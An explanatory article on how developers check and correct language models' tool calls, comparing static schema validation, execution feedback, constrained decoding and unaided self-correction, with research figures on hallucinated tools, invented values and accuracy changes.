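# Correcting language models' tool calls with external checks: static validation, execution feedback and unaided self-correction

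## What is a tool call, how does it go wrong, and how does a correction loop work?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It can only produce text, so it needs other software to look up the weather, query a database or issue a refund. Developers have the model write requests, known as tool calls, in a fixed format that ordinary programs can carry out. Models often make mistakes in these calls, such as naming programs that do not exist, leaving out required information or filling in values that nobody supplied. Developers therefore check the calls, send any reported errors back to the model and ask it to try again. How much the second attempt helps depends on the check as much as on the model. A check that misses most errors changes little, and one that rejects correct calls can make the results worse.

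### Tools, schemas and calls

Most tools sit behind an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A weather service may accept a place name, for instance, and return a temperature. The model never sees the service's code. It sees a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool: its name, its parameters (the pieces of information it takes), their types and their allowed values. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, uses a weather tool as an example. With one more parameter, for the number of days, its schema could look like this:

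```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Forecast for one place",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "days": {"type": "integer"},
      "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "days", "units"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The last line forbids any parameter that the schema does not list. If a user asks about the next three days in Paris, the model should write something close to this:

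```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "days": 3, "units": "celsius"}}
```

At this point the call is only text, and no tool has run. In the sequence OpenAI describes, the developer's application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools, receives the call, runs the matching code and sends the output back. The model then answers the user or writes another call. Because the application runs the tool, it can inspect the call first. Many applications connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes its schemas and answers calls in a common format.

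### The correction loop

Suppose the model writes `"days": "three"` where the schema requires a whole number. A correction loop then runs as follows.

1. The model writes the call, working from the user's request and the schemas.
2. A check examines the call and finds text where a number belongs.
3. The application adds a message to the conversation, after the faulty call: `days` must be an integer.
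4. The model writes again. Its input now holds the request, its own failed attempt and the message. The model itself has not changed, only the text that it continues.
5. The loop stops when the check accepts a call or when the budget of attempts runs out.

The budget matters because some errors are never corrected. *AutoFeedback* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a system that corrects API requests, sets a maximum number of rounds to keep the loop from running forever. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude models retry an invalid request two or three times and then apologise to the user. An accepted call may still be wrong, because acceptance means only that the check detected no errors.

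In step 3, the error message may not reach the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, separates protocol errors, which concern the request itself, from tool execution errors, which come back as a result with an error flag. Client software should pass tool execution errors to the model but may withhold protocol errors. Earlier wording left it unclear which kind of error a bad argument was. The Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal that settled this, describes how the coding program Cursor would send a date in 2024 and then repeat the same request three times because the explanation of the error did not reach the model. Argument errors now go to the model. A call to an unknown tool still counts as a protocol error, so a model that invents a tool may never receive the error message.

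The information in step 3 can come from three places.

In **unaided self-correction**, usually called intrinsic self-correction in the literature, the application asks the model to review its own call and revise it if necessary, without any external check. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) divides correction among a model that writes the output, a critic that finds faults and a refiner that fixes them. In unaided self-correction, one model fills all three roles. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey, found no reliable evidence that this works on general tasks through prompting alone.

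**Static validation** checks a call against a schema, documentation or rules without running it. The Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK does this automatically. If a model passes "California" to a tool that takes two-letter state codes, the SDK rejects the call before the tool's own code starts, so the rejected call can't issue a refund or change a record. The model receives a message that the value exceeds the two-character limit and can then try again.

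**Execution feedback** is the result, empty result, error code or message that comes back when the application runs the call. It can expose faults that the schema cannot express. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked a route-planning service for directions with latitude and longitude in the wrong order. The service returned only `info_code: 20000`, so *AutoFeedback* looks up such codes in the documentation and adds the explanation, in this case that longitude comes first. The same system also scans each request statically before sending it, and many working systems combine static checks with execution feedback. The drawback of execution feedback is that the call has already run, which is harmless for a route query but may not be for a bank transfer.

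Some experiments also use an oracle signal, where the experimenter knows the right answer and lets the model revise only when its answer is wrong. Kamoi and colleagues class these set-ups as unrealistic because a deployed system does not have the right answer to check against.

### How calls fail, and which failures are hallucinations

A tool hallucination, in the narrow sense, is a call that names a tool or parameter that does not exist, or that supplies a value with no basis in the request or the data. Many failed calls are nothing of the kind. The weather tool can illustrate both sorts:

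| Failure | Example | Tool hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | The call lacks its closing brace | No |
| Invented tool | A call to `get_climate_report`, which no schema lists | Yes |
| Invented parameter | `"humidity": true` added to `get_weather` | Yes |
| Wrong type | `"days": "three"` | No |
| Well-formed but wrong value | "Paris, Texas" for a user who meant France | Only if the value has no basis in the request or data |
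| Wrong tool | A forecast request goes to a real tool for past weather | No |
| Missing login or permission | A correct call with an expired access key | No |
| Silent failure | An invented station code returns an empty list, and the model reports no rain | When an invented name or value caused it |

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, also count real but unsuitable tools, repeated identical calls, invalid JSON (the text format of the examples above) and values of the wrong type. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, extend the word to errors of reasoning, perception, memory and communication between models. One paper's hallucination rate may therefore include missing braces that another paper's excludes, and a method that repairs only braces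 can lower a rate that includes them.

The names of invented tools are often close to real ones. In *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with tools, a model called `Attraction_Finish` when the list contained only `Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps`. The model's expectations about what a tool should be called seem to play a large part. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name, while the input still contained everything the model needed. The share of queries on which Llama 3.1 8B chose an unavailable or incorrect tool rose from 22.8% to 50.4%, and errors were most frequent where the model's expectations about the name were strongest.

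A program can catch an invented name by looking it up. Iyer

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) groups invented tools, undeclared or missing arguments, and values of the wrong type together, because comparing a call with the list of schemas exposes them all. "Borrowed" arguments are harder to detect. If a model names one tool but fills in arguments it meant for another, and those arguments happen to fit, the call is identical to a valid one, and the schema doesn't record which tool the arguments were meant for.

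Invented values pose the same difficulty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that when a user leaves out a required detail, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. The invented detail can still satisfy the schema. OpenAI's strict mode, which makes the model's output follow the schema as the model writes it, guarantees that a value has the right form, but not that it is true. A correction message may even lead the model to invent a value. Anthropic notes that a missing parameter usually means the model lacked the information, and that the model, on receiving the error, will try again with the parameter filled in.

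Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a manufacturing case in which such a value caused a silent failure. A user asked about defects at a factory's bonding station. The model queried the database for station `BOND-1`, but the station's identifier was `S4`. The query ran without error and returned zero rows. The model took this to mean that no failures had occurred and reported excellent quality, although the station had the highest defect-report rate on the line that week. In a test of 72 calls with free-text parameters, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

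In login and permission failures, by contrast, the call is sound but the service refuses it. Adobe's *Top level errors* lists insufficient permissions among the errors that a tool returns in its result, so the model may well receive the message, but rewording the call will not produce a valid key. A loop that cannot distinguish this failure from a bad argument will use up its attempts without fixing it.

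*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that the main difficulty had shifted from syntax errors to errors of meaning and logic, which schemas are poorly suited to catch.

### Counting gains and losses

A correction round does two things at once: it repairs some wrong calls and it spoils some right ones. Five quantities describe the outcome. *A* is the initial accuracy, the share of calls that are right before any check. The detection rate *d* is the share of wrong calls that the check flags, and the repair rate *r* is the share of those that the model then corrects. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of right calls that the check flags as wrong, and *b* is the share of those that the model then breaks. If calls without a flag stay as they are, accuracy after one round is

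**A(1 − f·b) + (1 − A)·d·r**

The first term counts right calls that survive, the second wrong calls that the round repairs.

In an invented example, two checks each run on 2,000 calls, 70% of which are right. The careful check flags 360 of the 600 wrong calls (*d* = 0.6), and the model repairs 252 of those (*r* = 0.7). It also flags 70 of the 1,400 right calls (*f* = 0.05), and the model breaks 35 of those (*b* = 0.5). That leaves 1,617 right calls, an accuracy of about 0.81.

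A noisy check has *d* = 0.4, *r* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. It flags 240 wrong calls, of which the model repairs 72, and 280 right ones, of which the model breaks 112. Accuracy falls to 0.68 even though the model leaves most of the wrongly flagged calls intact, because there are so many right calls for the check to flag.

That last effect grows with the quality of the model. With all four rates held fixed, the same two checks give these results:

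| Accuracy before | After the careful check | After the noisy check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.8% | 52.0% |
| 70% | 80.9% | 68.0% |
| 90% | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| 95% | 94.7% | 88.0% |
| 98% | 96.4% | 90.4% |

A round helps only while *A* is below d·r / (d·r + f·b), which is about 0.944 for the careful check and 0.60 for the noisy one. A check that raises a mediocre model's accuracy by eleven points therefore slightly lowers a very good model's. Holding the rates fixed probably overstates how much the check helps a better model, since the errors that model still makes may be harder to detect.

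Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, describes the same balance using a correction rate (here d·r) and a corruption rate (f·b). For accuracy to stay the same, the correction rate must be three times the corruption rate if the model starts at 75% accuracy, and nineteen times if it starts at 95%. Reitich's measurements come from arithmetic problems, not tool calls, but they show how large both rates can be. When Llama 3.2 received a worked solution from another model, Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but made 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and made 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

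The formula is an identity, so it always fits the calls used to measure its rates. It predicts results on new tasks only if those rates stay the same, and they can change with the model, the check, the message or the task. In unaided self-correction, the steps often can't be observed separately, because the model may rewrite a call without first declaring it wrong. An experimenter then sees only the products d·r and f·b.

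*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two products stay constant for a question over repeated rounds, the chance of a right answer converges to a fixed level. For the invented checks, that level is the break-even point, so accuracy would rise towards 94% with the careful check and fall towards 60% with the noisy one. A static validator cannot reach 94% here, because it applies the same rules each time and so never catches a wrong call that it passed in the first round. With *d* = 0.6 and 70% of calls right at the start, extra rounds cannot take accuracy above 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.6, or 88%.

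## Can a model correct its output when it is given no outside facts?

Unaided self-correction helps when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. On other tasks, it tends to leave accuracy roughly unchanged or lower it. Kamoi and colleagues identify a hypothesis behind much of the research, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, but tests on most tasks have not supported it. If self-correction worked reliably, it would be the easiest check to run, because it needs no schema, documentation or live service. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems, exam questions and puzzles, so conclusions about tool calls rest partly on inference.

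### The early methods and the oracle signal

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), one model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. In Reflexion (Shinn et al.), a model that has failed at a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Both teams reported gains, but Reflexion also used outside feedback. In some experiments this feedback came from a game or a code interpreter, and in a question-answering experiment the model's answer was checked against the correct one to decide whether it should try again.

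*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared self-correction with and without a check against the correct answer. It tested models on GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). Each round of review took two extra calls to the model. The first used a prompt such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the second asked for a new answer based on that criticism. In the oracle version, the experimenters stopped the review as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. In the unaided version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

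| Model and task | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the oracle signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The GPT-4 samples were small (200 questions for each of the first two tasks and 100 for HotpotQA), so a two-point difference there means little, but accuracy fell after review in every row. It also fell when the review prompt was reworded. With three different wordings, one round of review lowered Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%.

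The last column is weak evidence of self-correction because the loop stops once the answer is right, so it can never change a right answer to a wrong one. Even random guessing would raise accuracy under those conditions. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would find the right answer half the time, raising accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% with the oracle signal.

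### Why a second look can lower accuracy

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 was asked how much someone spends on yogurt over 30 days if they buy two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it reported a nonexistent mistake and gave a wrong total. Across GSM8K, it kept its first answer about three times in four, and when it changed an answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

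The formula from the previous section, A(1 − f·b) + (1 − A)·d·r, helps explain this. Suppose a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it flags both at the same rate (*d* = *f*). If it then answered the flagged questions again from scratch, its accuracy would on average stay the same, because a fresh attempt is as likely to be right as the first. Something else must therefore cause the fall in accuracy, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it is the review prompt. The first answer was already the model's best response to the question. A request to find problems adds no information about the question but pushes the model towards a different answer. On CommonSenseQA the wrong options are often plausible, so the model easily finds one to switch to.

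Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured how often eleven models corrected their wrong answers and how often they spoiled their right ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 3.2% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, because it had so many more right answers than wrong ones. At those rates, self-correction raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 88%. Llama 3 8B spoiled 8.3% of its right answers, but it also corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones and started at 71.0%, so its accuracy rose to 78.1%.

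Prompts that lead a model to correct more of its wrong answers mostly also lead it to change more of its right answers to wrong ones. When the prompt simply repeated the question, Llama 3 8B corrected 29.3% of its wrong answers and changed 9.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, averaged over three tasks. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these shares to 14.6% and 3.8%, and one that stressed criticism raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%.

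Much of the harm from unaided self-review comes from models finding errors in correct work. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about materials science, self-review by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. Where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it. Checking a solution in this field often takes nearly the same knowledge as finding it, so a model that doesn't know enough to solve a problem usually can't recognise its mistake.

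### What a fair comparison needs

Kamoi and colleagues argue that the literature fails to separate three questions: whether a model can improve its own best answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other ways of getting a good answer. To test the first, an experiment must give the model the same information when it answers and when it corrects, start from the best answer the model can produce, and avoid using the correct answer to guide the correction. Testing the third requires a comparison with a strong alternative method.

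Self-correction can look more useful than it is when the first prompt doesn't state a requirement clearly. In one of the original Self-Refine experiments, the task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback step made clear that every concept had to appear. Correction raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 81.8% before any correction, and the same correction procedure then lowered coverage to 75.1%. An experimenter could make the same mistake with tool calls by leaving a rule out of the schema and mentioning it only in the review prompt.

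Some of the largest gains in Tie, Yuan and colleagues' *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) are suspect for the same reason. The paper compares correction methods across several models, using about 100 questions from each dataset. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests a fault in the first prompt or in how the experimenters extracted the answers. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while telling the models to reason step by step, with no review, raised it by 5.5. Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without external tools and raised it by 3.4 with them.

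Review also requires extra model calls. An answer followed by two rounds of criticism and revision takes five calls. The same five calls could instead produce five independent answers, from which a program picks the most common, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%.

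Two papers from 2026 show how much the comparison between self-correction and voting depends on the computation each method uses. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to each problem, revise each one through four rounds of self-criticism, and then vote. The small model Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 58.0% on a set of mathematics problems, against 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. Each round took three calls per solution, so the method used 104 calls, compared with eight for the plain vote. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026), Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues gave revision and voting the same amount of computation. Their best revision method tied with voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. About half of the first revisions repeated the original solution word for word.

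Voting works only if the right answer appears among the samples more often than any wrong one. If the conversation lacks a fact that a tool call requires, a model may invent the same plausible value every time, and the vote would then select that value.

### Naming the fix, naming the problem or only saying "wrong"

An error message contains at least two pieces of information: that something is wrong, and what it is. Measuring how much the second adds requires a group that receives only the first. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran this comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*.

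The researchers started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by planting a different kind of error in each: it reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped a name or number for a related one, or inverted a logical condition. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers, either with no feedback or with a short, casual message of the kind a user might type. The message gave the fix, pointed to the problem without fixing it, or said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers tried the last two kinds of message on 400 answers each. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had removed the planted error.

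| Message | Errors removed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors removed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only "wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Names the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, being told only "wrong" produced about a third of the improvement that came from being given the fix. Naming the problem produced about half of that improvement for Qwen3-8B and over two-thirds for Gemini 3 Flash. An appendix gives lower rates for Gemini 3 Flash, but in the same order (81.7% with no message, 84.9% with "wrong" and 90.9% with the problem named). The appendix also shows that when the error was a reversed cause and effect, Gemini 3 Flash did worse with "wrong" (79.6%) than with no message (84.8%).

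These figures overstate how much a bare "wrong" helps. Every answer in the experiment was faulty, so the message was always true, which makes it an oracle signal. A real check sometimes marks a correct call as wrong, and this experiment could not measure the resulting harm. The top row also doesn't measure how well models find their own mistakes, because the errors came from deliberate edits to another model's answers. In real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of users' complaints without seeing the feedback and 89% with it, while Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. The judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on those conversations, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

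In another test from the same study, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had removed the error. Gemini picked the right revision 87.7% of the time for answers it had been able to repair without help, and 72.2% of the time for answers it had needed feedback to repair. Errors that a model cannot fix alone are thus also harder for it to recognise, which makes it less reliable as its own critic on the errors for which it most needs one.

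Much of the difficulty seems to be in locating the error. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models corrected their reasoning better once they knew where the mistake was. However, even exact feedback does not guarantee success. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues told 19 models exactly which requirements their texts still broke, and average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%.

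### Where checking is easier than producing

Kamoi and colleagues do allow that unaided correction can work when an answer divides into parts that the model can check separately, such as the entries in a list.

The strongest case for unaided self-correction comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). One of its tasks was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that all of the formula's many short conditions hold. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions in turn. After the models reviewed their answers once, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

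On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gains were larger on types of BBEH task whose answers were easier to verify, as rated by other language models (a correlation of 0.65). In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply correct, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

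The study compared a single answer with an answer followed by a review. It did not test a vote among several answers or a fresh attempt using the same amount of compute, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. On SAT, a second try alone is very unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a model that retried without assessing its first answer would have changed many more right answers to wrong ones.

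Checking a tool call partly resembles SAT, because the schema is in the model's input and the model can compare each argument with its required type. An ordinary program can make the same comparison exactly and with very little computation, so unaided review adds little here, even though this is where it is most likely to succeed. The factory query for station `BOND-1`, whose real identifier was `S4`, is the opposite case. If nothing in the conversation contains the real identifier, the model cannot recover it by rereading. Other calls satisfy the schema but contradict the request, such as a forecast for Paris, Texas, when the user has mentioned France. Unaided review is most likely to be useful for these calls, because the model can use evidence from the conversation that a schema check cannot. None of these experiments measured how often it succeeds.

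### Models that reason before they answer

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually went straight to an answer. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, first write out long working in which they often check a step, reject it and start again. This kind of correction works. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' working and let them continue. The success rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only a little, while the average drop was 78.1 points for models under 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 41.7 points for larger ones.

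Models without reasoning training seem to have some of the same ability but often fail to use it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports a study by Tsui in which 14 such models often left errors in their own output uncorrected but fixed identical errors presented as someone else's text. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), reasoning models have little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

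Models still generally improve little when they review a completed answer without outside feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten points, and an answer passed only if it met every point. Each model had up to five turns, and in the unaided condition it could stop whenever it judged its answer good enough. GPT-5's pass rate went from 27.5% to 29.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 8.1% to 7.9%. Among the commercial reasoning models, changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.6. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

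The same models improved greatly when told which points they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. That feedback was an oracle signal taken from the marking scheme, so these gains are little evidence of what a deployed system could achieve. They do show that the models could make most of the repairs once they knew what to repair. When given only half of the checklist, models generally fixed the points on it and continued to miss the others.

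A later review may add so little because a reasoning model has already removed the errors that its own checks can find while reasoning. The errors left in its final answer are mostly those that its checks miss. Planted errors are different because the model had no earlier chance to catch them. Results in *RiddleBench* (2025) are consistent with this explanation. The reasoning model QwQ 32B recognized its own flawed reasoning as flawed in 17.3% of trials, compared with 44.1% for another model's flawed reasoning.

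Newer models' results therefore weaken the 2023 finding but do not overturn it. *RefineBench* shows no drop as large as GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, but the gains are small and some models still get slightly worse. The newest models in these tests are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

More reasoning may not help much even when the model starts over. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models answer each of 150 competition mathematics problems 16 times, and took each model's majority answer. When that answer was wrong, the right one was among the 16 in only 43% of cases. The researchers then drew eight more responses and changed the majority answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When five or six had to agree, ordinary reasoning changed very few answers, and when seven or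 eight had to agree, it changed none. When the models wrote programs instead and the researchers ran them, requiring six to agree corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. This does not prove that running the code made the difference, since writing a program may also lead a model to approach the problem differently.

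## What can a static checker detect, and what does only a live call reveal?

A static checker finds only departures from the schema. Running the call shows whether a record exists, whether the service accepts the login and what the data contain. However, a wrong call can return a normal-looking result, and some calls can't be undone. A simulated run avoids irreversible effects, but its replies are partly made up.

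### One call through a static checker

Suppose a tool called `get_stock_price` has one required text parameter, `symbol`, and two optional ones: `days`, a whole number from 1 to 365, and `currency`, which must be `USD` or `EUR`. A checker can work through a call in this order:

| Step | Question | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Is the text valid JSON? | The closing brace is missing |
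| Tool | Is the tool on the list? | `fetch_share_price` |
| Required arguments | Is `symbol` there? | Only `"days": 5` |
| Unknown arguments | Does the schema list every argument? | `"exchange": "NASDAQ"` |
| Types | Is each value of the right type? | `"days": "five"` |
| Ranges | Is each number within its limits? | `"days": 900` |
| Allowed values | Is each fixed choice on its list? | `"currency": "euros"` |

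A static checker has to parse the call first, because it can't look for arguments in text it can't read. After that, it can stop at the first fault or report them all. *CYGNET* (Tomczak, 2026), a checker for database queries written by language models, offers both modes. A full list may save the model several rounds of correction.

A static checker would accept the call `get_stock_price(symbol="Apple Inc.")` because it parses, the tool exists, the required argument is present, and its value is text. But the tool needs the ticker `AAPL`. In this example from *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), that requirement appears only in the tool's description, which is ordinary English that a rule-based checker doesn't interpret. Similarly, the example smart-light tool in Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* declares brightness to be a whole number but gives the range, 0 to 100, only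 in the description, so a type check would accept a brightness of 250.

Developers can move some of these requirements into the schema. For example, a pattern of one to five capital letters would reject "Apple Inc.". It would also reject `BRK.B`, a real Berkshire Hathaway ticker, and accept `APLE`, the ticker of the hotel owner Apple Hospitality REIT. A better pattern could admit `BRK.B`, but no format rule can determine which company the user meant.

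Tomczak found the same boundary in database queries. *CYGNET* caught all the syntax errors and all the violations of the database's declared constraints, with no false alarms across 1,135 queries. It caught none of the errors in which a query named a property that existed but was the wrong one. It also rejected 39 of 683 valid queries by other authors, because its grammar covered an older version of the query language. A tool checker can raise the same kind of false alarm if a service adds a parameter and nobody updates the schema.

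### Constrained decoding and strict schemas

Software can prevent format errors instead of reporting them afterwards. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained decoding, in which a program tests whether each token could continue the text without breaking a constraint. The program sets the probability of every failing token to zero, and the next token comes from the rest. If a number must follow `"days":`, the program blocks a quotation mark and allows a digit, so the model can't write `"five"`.

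OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this as a strict mode. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the tool name is then always a real one and the arguments always follow the schema. A booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers receives `2`, never `"2"` or `"two"`. The details in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* narrow these guarantees:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
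|---|---|---|
| Numeric ranges | Enforced, except for fine-tuned models | Not enforced during writing |
| Fixed lists of values | Enforced | Enforced, except for capitalisation |
| Optional parameters | Developers must mark every parameter as required, but can allow an empty value (`null`) | Allowed, up to 24 per request |
| Refusals and replies cut off at the length limit | May not match the schema | May not match the schema |

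Anthropic also limits each request to 20 strict tools. Its software libraries move an unsupported range into the parameter's description, and some check the finished output against the original schema. So a static checker is still useful even with strict mode on. With OpenAI, a developer who leaves out the strict setting may also get unenforced calls. The Responses interface tries to convert the schema and doesn't enforce it if the conversion fails, while the older Chat Completions interface leaves enforcement off.

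Strict schemas improve correctness more when more of the errors are format errors. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three small open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3 8B, the share of valid calls rose from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. If the calls that were already valid did not change, about two-thirds of the newly valid calls were still wrong.

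The gains were much larger when Maninger and colleagues had models write code that called real web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Constrained decoding eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. The share of correct calls rose by an average of 143% or 209%, depending on how much of the call the prompt contained. The prompts named the service and the task but did not include the service's documentation, so the constraint probably helped by ruling out wrong names when the model would otherwise have had to remember the right ones. This benefit is smaller when the model has the full schema in its input, as in ordinary tool calling.

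In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), constrained decoding brought all five models tested to 100% valid output on 14 tasks, but some of the valid outputs were still wrong. Where a model had written a price as the text `"$4.98"`, the constraint produced the correct number. On a task that required searching the web and then sending an email, Qwen3 0.6B only ever wrote the search call, which was valid because the schema allowed a list with one call. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls under one of the constraints, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

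A valid tool name can still be the wrong one. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), software forced two models to pick from the available functions without reasoning first. This eliminated invented names, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose a wrong function in 24.5% of cases and the 7-billion-parameter model in 9.5%.

Constraints can also interfere with the decision to call no tool. As *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out, a list of ten permitted tool names may leave out the answer "none of these". Developers using Google's interface can choose "Any" mode, which forces the model to write a call, or "Validated" mode, which also permits an ordinary reply, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API*. Allowing the model to choose no tool may not be enough, though. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) included "None" among the allowed values. On one test, the constraint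 raised correct tool selection by Qwen2.5 7B from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another, which measured reliability, the score of Qwen2.5 3B fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the constraint pushed the model towards naming a tool when none was suitable.

Required parameters can also lead a model to invent values. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it. For example, if a station identifier is required, the model has to fill in a value even when the input doesn't provide one.

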